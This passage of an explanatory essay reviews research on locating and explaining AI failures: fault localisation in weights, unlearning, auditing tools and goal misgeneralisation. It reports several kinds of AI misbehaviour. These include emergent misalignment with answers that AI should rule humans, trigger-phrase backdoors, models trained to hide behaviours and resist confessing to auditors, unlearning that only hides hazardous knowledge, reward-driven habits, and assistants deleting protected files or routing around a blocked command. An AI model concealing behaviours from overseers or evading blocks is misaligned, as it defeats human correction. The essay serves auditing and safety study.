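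Tracing explained little of the variation even in tests that left plenty to explain. ROME may have left little, because it raised the probability of the new answer by more than 96% of the possible amount at every layer tested except the last. The researchers also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2%.

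Hase and colleagues conclude that finding where a run carries information about the fact, as tracing does, is different from finding where an engineer can edit the model to change the answer. Each layer adds to the same running list of numbers, so an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. Meng and colleagues had suggested that any of the middle layers could store any given fact. The evidence comes from short factual prompts in English and from models that are small by current standards, so it may not extend to more complex behaviour in large ones.

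A successful repair therefore does not show where the fault was. The same is true of fixes outside the network. A sandbox would have stopped GPT-5.6 from deleting a user's home directory, but the model produced the wrong command.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives a starker example. An earlier method had identified 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-weight model as the place where the model represents truthfulness. (Each attention block has several heads working in parallel.) Adjusting those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while adjusting 16 random heads in the same way mostly did not.

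The adjustment was crude, however, so Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could for each set of heads. Edits to the chosen heads and edits to random heads both worked about as well as fine-tuning the model to be truthful. The researchers also edited 24 randomly picked heads one at a time, and five of these edits were as effective. The original method had not picked out any of the five heads as important. If editing any one of five heads is enough to produce truthful answers, the success of an edit to one of them is poor evidence that truthfulness is located there.

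Other studies suggest that localisation can still help if it finds the right parts of the model. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the parts that retrieve a fact from the parts that put it into the required format. Editing the formatting parts changes the answer to one kind of question, but the model can still produce the fact in another form. Edits to the parts that first retrieve the fact held up better.

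To measure localisation properly, researchers need to know in advance which weights hold the information. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose those weights themselves. They took 1,200 profiles of fictional people from an existing dataset, with phone numbers, driver's licences and other private details, and divided them into six groups. They then continued training two existing models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, and let text about each group change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the available weights. Finally, they applied leading methods of unlearning, which try to make a trained model forget something.

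The existing methods worked well judged by the models' answers, but most of their changes were to the wrong weights, and other techniques could recover the private details. When the researchers specified which weights a simple unlearning method should change, the details were much harder to recover. The facts were therefore stored in particular weights in these models, but the existing methods did not find them.

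Knowledge that nobody planted also tends to survive unlearning. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous cybersecurity knowledge rather than remove it. They studied 23 models, according to Inc. Russia, and 14 still gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning. Altering a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons (the individual units of the feed-forward blocks) brought some of the knowledge back.

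An engineer who claims to have found a fault at a particular place in the weights should show that an edit there works, that equally careful edits at random places work less well, and that the failure does not return when users reword the request or the developer trains the model a little further.

### Emergent misalignment

Sometimes it is much easier to establish what caused a failure than where it is in the weights. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and doesn't tell the user. The examples were only about code, but the resulting model sometimes praised dictators, gave dangerous advice or said that AI should rule over humans.

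On eight questions the researchers selected, the fine-tuned model gave such answers about 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. On a broader set they had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%. The 20% figure therefore overstates how often an ordinary user would notice something wrong, but even 6% is remarkable for a model fine-tuned only on code.

The researchers then changed the training data. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did one fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had explicitly requested for a computer security class. The code in that version was just as bad, so insecure code alone can't be the cause. The misalignment depended on the assistant giving insecure code to a user who had not asked for it. In another version, the examples contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt.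 That model misbehaved about half the time when the phrase was present and almost never without it, so a test that omitted the phrase would have missed the problem.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's activations into features, then compared the features before and after fine-tuning. One feature that had become more active responded, in ordinary text, mostly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Artificially increasing this feature made the original model give misaligned answers, and reducing it in the misaligned models decreased their misalignment. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour.

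Wang and Veitch's objection applies here too, because other features might have controlled the behaviour just as well. But the researchers chose this feature partly because it stood out when they compared the two models. Its activity in ordinary text also suggests that the model had already learned from its original training data how unpleasant characters talk, and that fine-tuning on bad code made it more likely to talk that way, which would explain the bad advice. Shone and Dunlap's work on individual neurons supports this explanation. They compared several fine-tuned models, including emergently misaligned ones, with the originals and found that fine-tuning reuses functions that the neurons had acquired in the original training.

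The quick recovery is encouraging for repair, but it doesn't prove that the fault is gone. Training on a few hundred examples may only have made the bad behaviour less likely, just as most unlearning seems to make knowledge less likely to appear without removing it.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Comparing a model with its earlier version also works when the investigator doesn't know what the fine-tuning was for. A list of several billion small weight changes is hard to interpret, so researchers instead give both versions the same text and compare their activations.

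*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows how much comparing a fine-tuned model with its original can reveal. The researchers ran 10,000 ordinary texts through both models. For each of the first five token positions, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences across the texts. They then identified the words that each average difference made more probable. They also scaled the average difference and added it to the model's activations as it generated text.

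For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "Culinary". When the researchers added the difference and asked the model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing about a cake-baking method. The texts they had used to find the difference had nothing to do with cakes, so fine-tuning had apparently pushed the model towards the subject regardless of the input.

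The study covered 33 fine-tuned models, based on seven original models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They included models with emergent misalignment and a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. An agent that used the activation differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only prompt the models, and more than 30 times better at identifying specific details.

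These traces are probably clearer than those an investigator would find in most commercial models. The examples in each fine-tuning set were all about much the same thing, and the researchers suspect that the models overfitted to it. Mixing in ordinary text during fine-tuning mostly removed the traces, although it sometimes also made the model learn the intended behaviour less well. Developers normally train on far more varied data, so success with these models is weak evidence that an investigator could find a fault that arose in ordinary training.

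### Which tools find hidden behaviour

An investigator may not know that there is a failure to explain. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested which tools help an auditor find one. The researchers trained each version of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Some versions learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained them not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The four combinations for each behaviour made 56 models.

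An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess described the hidden behaviour.

| Tools available to the agent, besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, in many variations | 58.0% |
| Getting the model to write the user's messages, in many variations | 53.2% |
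| Writing the start of the model's reply, in many variations | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, without the variations | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

A second language model produced the variations, and the three techniques helped only when the agent could use that model. Tools that read or changed the activations of the model under investigation did less well. For models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for the models that had learned from conversations. After the stronger training against confession, tools that had helped with easier models often made the agent perform worse.

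Part of the difficulty came from the agent, which could get good evidence from a tool and then fail to use it, distinguish it from noise, or turn it into a hypothesis. Karvonen and colleagues got a similar result when they tested activation readers on Gemma, although the output of those tools rarely contained the causal connection.

The overall rates also average over large differences between behaviours. With chat alone, the agent found the concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but the tendency to defer to users in only 17. With Petri's transcripts, it found them in 37 and 41 runs respectively. An auditor who has time for both methods should use both, even though Petri's transcripts lowered the overall rate.

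The results are good evidence that varied prompting is the best place to start. They are weaker evidence about tools for finding a fault in the weights, because the agent only had to describe the behaviour, not identify which training data or which part of the network produced it. An engineer who already knows that the assistant deletes protected files needs to know the cause more than another way to discover the deletions.

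### Tracing an output to training examples

The most direct way to test whether certain training examples caused a failure is to remove them, retrain the model and see whether the failure goes away. Betley and colleagues could compare whole datasets because fine-tuning takes little compute. Nobody could test each of the billions of passages in a large model's original training data this way, since every test would need a full training run.

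Influence functions estimate what would happen without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to modern neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). Suppose that θ stands for the trained weights and f for the output we want to explain, such as the log probability of the command that deletes notes.txt. If we remove one example z from a training set of n examples, then

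change in f ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

The rightmost term, ∇L(z, θ), is the gradient of the loss on the example, which shows how the example was pulling on each weight. The matrix H describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the removal of the example's pull into a movement of the weights, which is large in directions where the loss is flat. The leftmost term, ∇f(θ), shows how that movement would change the output.

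A model with one weight, θ, illustrates this. It always predicts θ, its loss on an example y is ½(θ − y)², and its training data are nine 1s and a single 11. Training sets θ to the average, which is 2. For the 11, ∇L = 2 − 11 = −9, while H and ∇f are both 1. Dividing by the ten examples gives an estimated change of −9/10, so removing the 11 should lower the prediction from 2 to 1.1. Retraining on the nine 1s would give 1. The estimate is slightly wrong because the formula assumes that removing one example makes only a small difference.

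The errors can be much larger in a real network. For a model with a billion weights, H would have 10^18 entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic approximated it for models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). For small models, the most influential passages often just shared words with the output, while for larger models they were more often related to it in meaning. But a passage's influence fell almost to zero if its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the prompt and answer.

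The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop training large models earlier. Basu and colleagues showed in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021) that the estimates can be poor for deep networks and depend heavily on the network's design and training. Bae and colleagues (2022) found that much of the mismatch arises because the estimates come closer to predicting the result of adjusting the finished model to remove an example's effect, while keeping the model near its current state, than the result of retraining from scratch. The first prediction may be more useful to someone planning a repair.

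Near-copies cause the same problem here as duplicated passages do in a prompt. If 200 similar transcripts all taught the assistant to clear out folders, each could get a low score. An influential example may also have nothing wrong with it. A transcript in which an assistant tidies a folder exactly as asked could still make the model more likely to delete notes.txt. The scores are best used to choose which examples to investigate. The engineer can then fine-tune one copy of the model with those examples and another without them, and compare how often each deletes the file.

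### Can a fault have a place at all?

Looking for a fault in a particular part of a network assumes that different parts do different things. For several years, most interpretability researchers doubted that individual neurons had distinct roles. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand, because many neurons respond to mixtures of apparently unrelated inputs. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a simple example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A hundred neurons could represent 4,950 concepts as pairs. An engineer who altered neuron 1 to fix a fault in how the network represents cats would also damage how it represents chairs.

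*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that this view is mostly wrong. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish that view. The essay counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. It attributes many apparent mixtures to concepts that branched out during training. For example, one neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

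Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single thing. It is also misleading to compare it with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret in 2023, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything*. A closer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7% figure. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. That is still a huge increase, although the tools and the standard also changed.

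Other studies give the claim some independent support. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that a model's own neurons describe its computations with as few active parts as sparse autoencoders, which require training a second model. Cammarata's colleagues tested whether short descriptions of neurons help predict when they fire. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) reports that a language model using these descriptions could tell passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy, though it also found that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

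In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron fires for at least two subjects with little in common, password cracking and the Bible, but has the same effect on the output in both. It makes the word "John" more likely, whether the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the Gospel writer John.

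Examples like this make it hard to say what "one job" means. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of the essay's neurons still look like mixtures. This seems a fair criticism of the 90% figure. It matters less for the prediction tests, because a description that predicts when a neuron fires is useful whether or not it counts as one concept.

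Even if each neuron had only one job, a single job could still be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. Larger models also use more neurons at a time. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the specialised parts of one model, its loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5% compared with 37.9%), but about twenty times as many neurons per token.

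A network can fail even when every neuron in it works correctly. When the assistant deletes notes.txt, some neurons may correctly register a temporary folder, others a request to delete things, and others the user's exception. If the exception has too little effect on the final command, the fault is in the balance between these groups. Nanda gives a related, deliberately silly example in which a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Accurately describing each neuron separately would not reveal the plan.

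Faults in the weights vary in how localized they are. A flipped bit can cause a fault in a single weight. A wrong fact may involve a few dozen or a few hundred neurons that an engineer can now interpret, and a general tendency to give harmful advice probably involves many more. Once an engineer finds the relevant neurons, seeing what each one contributes and what else an edit would affect matters more than how few there are, so neurons that are easier to interpret help with all of these faults.

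The way a model represents knowledge also affects how easily engineers can repair it. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared models while keeping the data and the unlearning methods the same. With all three methods, models that kept different kinds of knowledge more separate lost less of their other knowledge when researchers removed the targeted knowledge. Boglioni and colleagues had created this separation deliberately by deciding before training which weights each group of facts could change. A developer who expects to remove certain knowledge later could do something similar, but only for knowledge that someone has labeled in advance.

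## Learned objectives as explanations of failure

Engineers who trace a failure to the weights can sometimes point to a group of neurons or a set of training examples. Some explanations also attribute an aim to the model, for example that the assistant deleted notes.txt because training gave it the aim of keeping the folder tidy. Engineers can use such an explanation to predict what the assistant will do with files it hasn't been tested on, which they usually can't do with a list of neurons. But the explanation also depends on what it takes for a model to have an aim, and researchers disagree about that.

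### What counts as having an aim

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the intentional stance, one of his three strategies for predicting a system. We treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expect it to do whatever serves those wants. If the predictions are reliably good, then on Dennett's view the system has those wants, and there is no further fact about whether it "really" does.

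*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so; its designer did that. An observer could still say the cap aims to behave exactly like a bottle cap, but this adds nothing to a description of what the cap does.

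*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal definition of intention. Roughly, an agent acts in order to cause an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good for it had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurance is worth 100 to Bob and the garage 20, so he gains 80 by burning it and 0 by leaving it alone. If the insurer were certain to pay anyway, he would gain more by leaving the garage alone (100) than by burning it (80), so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still gain 0 by leaving the garage alone and 80 by burning it, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

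In general, let π be what the agent does, π̂ an alternative, and U the agent's utility. The agent intends the outcomes Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as π would make it]

and no smaller set of outcomes satisfies the inequality. (The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which the agent intends each outcome.) An observer who doesn't know U can instead guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues prove that the two tests agree if the agent always acts optimally and changes course only when it gains by doing so.

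The three accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same deletion. Suppose an assistant removes every file not on a project's file list, including notes.txt. Engineers then tell it that a nightly script will remove those files anyway.

| How the assistant works | Does "wants a tidy folder" predict well? | Does it search for tidy outcomes? | Does it stop when tidiness is guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
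| Deletes every unlisted file, whatever else happens | Mostly | No | No |
| Has the same rule, with an exception when a script will do the job | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compares plans, preferring tidy results and few steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Defining a learned objective as an aim that predicts behaviour across many situations is close to Dennett's account, and is enough to decide which projects are at risk. The other accounts matter more when someone tries to prevent the deletions. If engineers block the delete command, an assistant with a fixed rule will fail to delete the file, while one that compares plans may move it elsewhere.

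It can be difficult to guarantee an outcome without changing anything else that affects the model's answer. When Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin during a heart attack, it told the user to call for help. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that its first answer was meant to get the user medical attention. But GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. However, the addition also changed what the model knew. GPT-4 may have failed to recognise the instructions until the user named the explosive, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

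### The agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network agent to play it, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

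They call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent's skills carry over to a new situation, but it appears to pursue a different aim from the one its developers intended. Getting stuck or falling into a pit would have been a capability failure instead. The score alone can hide the difference. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, an agent trained the same way still got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, because the coin was often in its path.

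The reward was correct, but on every training level, going to the coin and going to the right-hand end required the same moves and earned the same reward, so nothing in the reward favoured the coin. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn whichever aim is easier, and "go right" was apparently easier to learn than "find the coin".

Including a few training levels that separate the right aim from the wrong one may not be enough to prevent an agent from learning the wrong one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider a case where scores range from 0 to 1 and only a fraction α of training levels separate the two aims. An agent that always pursues the wrong aim then scores, on average, at most α below the best possible score. If training accepts any agent within ε of that best score, and α is no larger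 than ε, it can accept an agent with the wrong aim. For example, if one level in a thousand separates the aims, pursuing the wrong one lowers the average score by at most 0.001. The theorem shows only that this can happen. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level also learned to go for coins in other parts of the level.

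Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing the training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that ignores the coin does worst where the coin has moved, so the method will keep selecting such levels. They prove that an agent within ε of the best result by this standard is also within ε of the best possible score in deployment, provided that training could have included the levels it meets there. In their experiments, training methods based on this idea resisted goal misgeneralisation better than ordinary training, though not always. The developer must also be able to create the separating levels and reward the right behaviour on them, which is much harder for an office assistant than for a video game.

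After the coin test, the agent might still have been heading for the wall rather than simply going right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which supports the view that it was simply going right. But the agent's critic, a second component that estimated future reward, had learned to favour something different. It gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them.

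Researchers have since produced similar failures in language models. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Google's small Gemma 3 1B model on answers from two invented characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. The fine-tuned model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then trained it further, rewarding correct answers to questions labelled A. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65.1%, but its accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero.

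The questions were the same under both labels, so the model can't have lost the knowledge needed to answer them. Training had made it answer as Alice almost every time. When the researchers rewarded answers to questions labelled B instead, it answered as Bob and refused the questions labelled A. In another version, the labels were years. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model's results for that year but left it doing badly on tasks from 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 did not help with 2027. A developer who kept retraining such a model on the previous year's tasks would therefore keep getting poor results on the current year's.

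These experiments show that rewarding good behaviour in one setting can make behaviour worse in another without any loss of ability. They don't show how often this happens by accident, because the researchers built the failure into the starting model. Neither character answered correctly under both labels, so training with the reward could not select one that did.

### Why behaviour alone does not settle the aim

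Moving the coin ruled out one aim, and making the wall permeable ruled out another. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of such testing can identify the right aim without further assumptions. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An observer sees only behaviour, meaning which action the agent takes in which situation.
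2. An aim leads to action only through something that turns aims into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the planner, and it includes the agent's skill, biases and false beliefs.
3. For any behaviour and any aim, there is a planner that would turn that aim into that behaviour. (One such planner ignores the aim and always produces the behaviour.)
4. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show which aim the agent has.

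Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about how machines could learn what people want, but the argument applies equally to people trying to work out what a machine is aiming at. The deletion of notes.txt fits all of these pairs:

| Aim | Planner |
|---|---|
| A tidy folder | Chooses effective ways to tidy |
| Keeping the user's notes | Mistakes notes.txt for a temporary file |
| An untidy folder | Always does the opposite of what would serve its aim |
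| None | Deletes unlisted files automatically |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest pair doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. The pair with no aim is about as short as any pair can be, because it needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A pair in which the agent's aim is to do exactly what it does is about as short. Reversing both the aim and the planner, as in the third row, adds almost nothing to the program. Realistic accounts are probably longer, since they have to specify which mistakes the agent makes and how often.

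This is a good objection to treating simplicity as proof of an aim, but it matters less for predictions. An assistant that wants a tidy folder and acts sensibly will delete the same files as one that wants an untidy folder and always acts against its aim, so an investigator who only wants to know which files are in danger doesn't have to choose between the two explanations. The choice matters if someone changes the planner. Improving how the assistant reads file names would save notes.txt if the assistant had mistaken it for a temporary file, but could make an assistant that wants tidiness delete files more thoroughly.

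An engineer can test that difference in a new situation by telling the assistant plainly that notes.txt is not temporary. If it then keeps the file, the mistaken-belief explanation gains support. If it deletes the file anyway, the aim of tidiness looks more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof holds even with such tests, because it assumes that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. New situations can eliminate a particular pair, but some contrived planner will always fit the results. To reject it, we need an assumption about planners, such as that an agent that skilfully avoids every obstacle on the way to the right-hand end isn't trying to reach the left. People routinely agree about one another's aims, so they must share assumptions of this kind.

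Langosco and colleagues specify a set of possible goals and a set of fixed programs with no goal, then compare how probable an agent's path is under each set. In a small grid maze, they calculated a 99.99% probability that a path to the goal's old location came from a goal-seeking agent. The probability was 6.7% for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting position changed. The method turns Dennett's approach into a calculation, but the result depends on which goals and programs the investigator includes, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger systems.

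Evidence from inside the model can also help, because the proof covers only behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B move through grid mazes to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the mazes made no significant difference to its performance, so it wasn't favouring one direction as the CoinRun agent did. But when the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with the useless key 67.3% of the time.

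An observer might conclude that the agent aimed to collect keys, or that it believed the key would be useful. Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the agent's activations and recovered a rough map of where it and the goal were in the maze. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map. A move that seems to pursue the wrong aim may therefore be sensible given the agent's slightly inaccurate map.

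This evidence is useful because it bears on what the agent believes, separately from what it does. It isn't conclusive, since a probe can find information that the model never uses. An investigator who had read only the CoinRun critic's values would also have wrongly expected the agent to stop at the wall. Internal evidence is most convincing when researchers change the representation and the behaviour changes as predicted.

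### Where the goblins came from

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the best-documented case from a widely used product, in which OpenAI's models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

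With GPT-5.4, the creatures became much more common, and a second investigation found them concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. This option added a system prompt telling the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, they therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses ((66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78).

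The prompt asked for playful language but didn't mention goblins, so OpenAI looked at the training. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, a reward that the company had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the answers with creature words. Comparing answers to the same task was sensible because creatures come up more often in some subjects than in others.

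The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as mentions increased during training with that prompt, they increased by almost the same proportion without it. OpenAI thinks that later training amplified the habit. The model produced goblins in some high-scoring answers, the company reused model-written answers as training examples, and the next round of training made goblins more likely again. Its training data for GPT-5.5 contained many such examples, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

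OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's responses. This changed the input but not the weights. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy option in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt, so by then the habit was in the weights. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company instructed the model in Codex to avoid mentioning goblins.

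The evidence for the reward's role is strong, because developers know that rewards change behaviour and this one clearly favoured the words. The feedback loop's role is supported by more circumstantial evidence, and to measure it OpenAI would have to train one copy of a model on the reused answers and another on the same answers with the mentions of creatures removed.

A habit of choosing certain words in playful metaphors also explains these facts, so they don't show that the models aimed to mention goblins. The spread beyond the Nerdy prompt is slight evidence against an aim of earning the reward, because a model that had this aim and could recognise when the reward applied would have had no reason to mention goblins elsewhere.

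Several experiments could distinguish an aim from a habit. If engineers banned the word "goblin", a model with an aim of bringing in creatures might find substitutes or steer the conversation towards folklore, whereas a habit tied to particular words should mostly disappear. If the user had already mentioned a goblin, an agent that only wanted one to appear would not need to add another. Engineers could also give the model a reason to avoid creatures, for instance by telling it that the user will reject any answer that contains one. OpenAI reports no such tests, and an ordinary verbal habit is the better explanation until someone does them. The appearance of raccoons and trolls doesn't show that the model had an aim, because rewarding one kind of playful metaphor could easily strengthen similar ones.

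### Consistent errors and random ones

The goblins at least formed a pattern, but many failures don't. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how much of a model's error is consistent and how much is random. They run the same model on the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is how much individual results scatter around the average. Error-incoherence, the study's term for the proportion of error that comes from variance, is the total variance over all tasks divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and approaches 1 if its mistakes are inconsistent.

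To see the difference, suppose two assistants each work on ten projects many times, and each deletes a protected file in 30% of all runs. Score a run 1 if the file survives and 0 if it doesn't:

| Assistant | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always deletes the file in three projects, never in the other seven | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletes the file in 30% of runs on every project | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.70 |

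An aim might explain the deletions in the three projects, especially if those were the only ones in which keeping the file made the folder untidy. It poorly explains why the other assistant deletes a file on one run and keeps it on the next. The weights and the prompt are the same on both runs, so any aim they give the model should be the same too. The runs differ in the random choice of tokens. An aim could still help explain why the rate is 30% instead of 1%, for example if a weak preference for tidiness competes with the user's instruction. But it would be only one influence on the rate, and the investigator would need to show that the rate changes when deleting the file would no longer make the folder tidier.

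Failing the same way every time doesn't show that a model has an aim, either. A model that has learned a wrong date will give that date every time, and a model with a broken tokenizer will also repeat its errors.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about safety. In every setting, the models' errors were less consistent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably less consistent.

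Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, while on the hardest ones their errors tended to become less consistent, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they improved more at aiming for the minimum than at reaching it reliably. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance, as expected, but an agent can't average irreversible actions, such as deleting a file.

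The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, pointing out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent even though it made almost no errors, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. The research team replied to the post, agreeing that "coherence" was a confusing word for the consistency of errors across samples and that some of its writing had overstated the implications.

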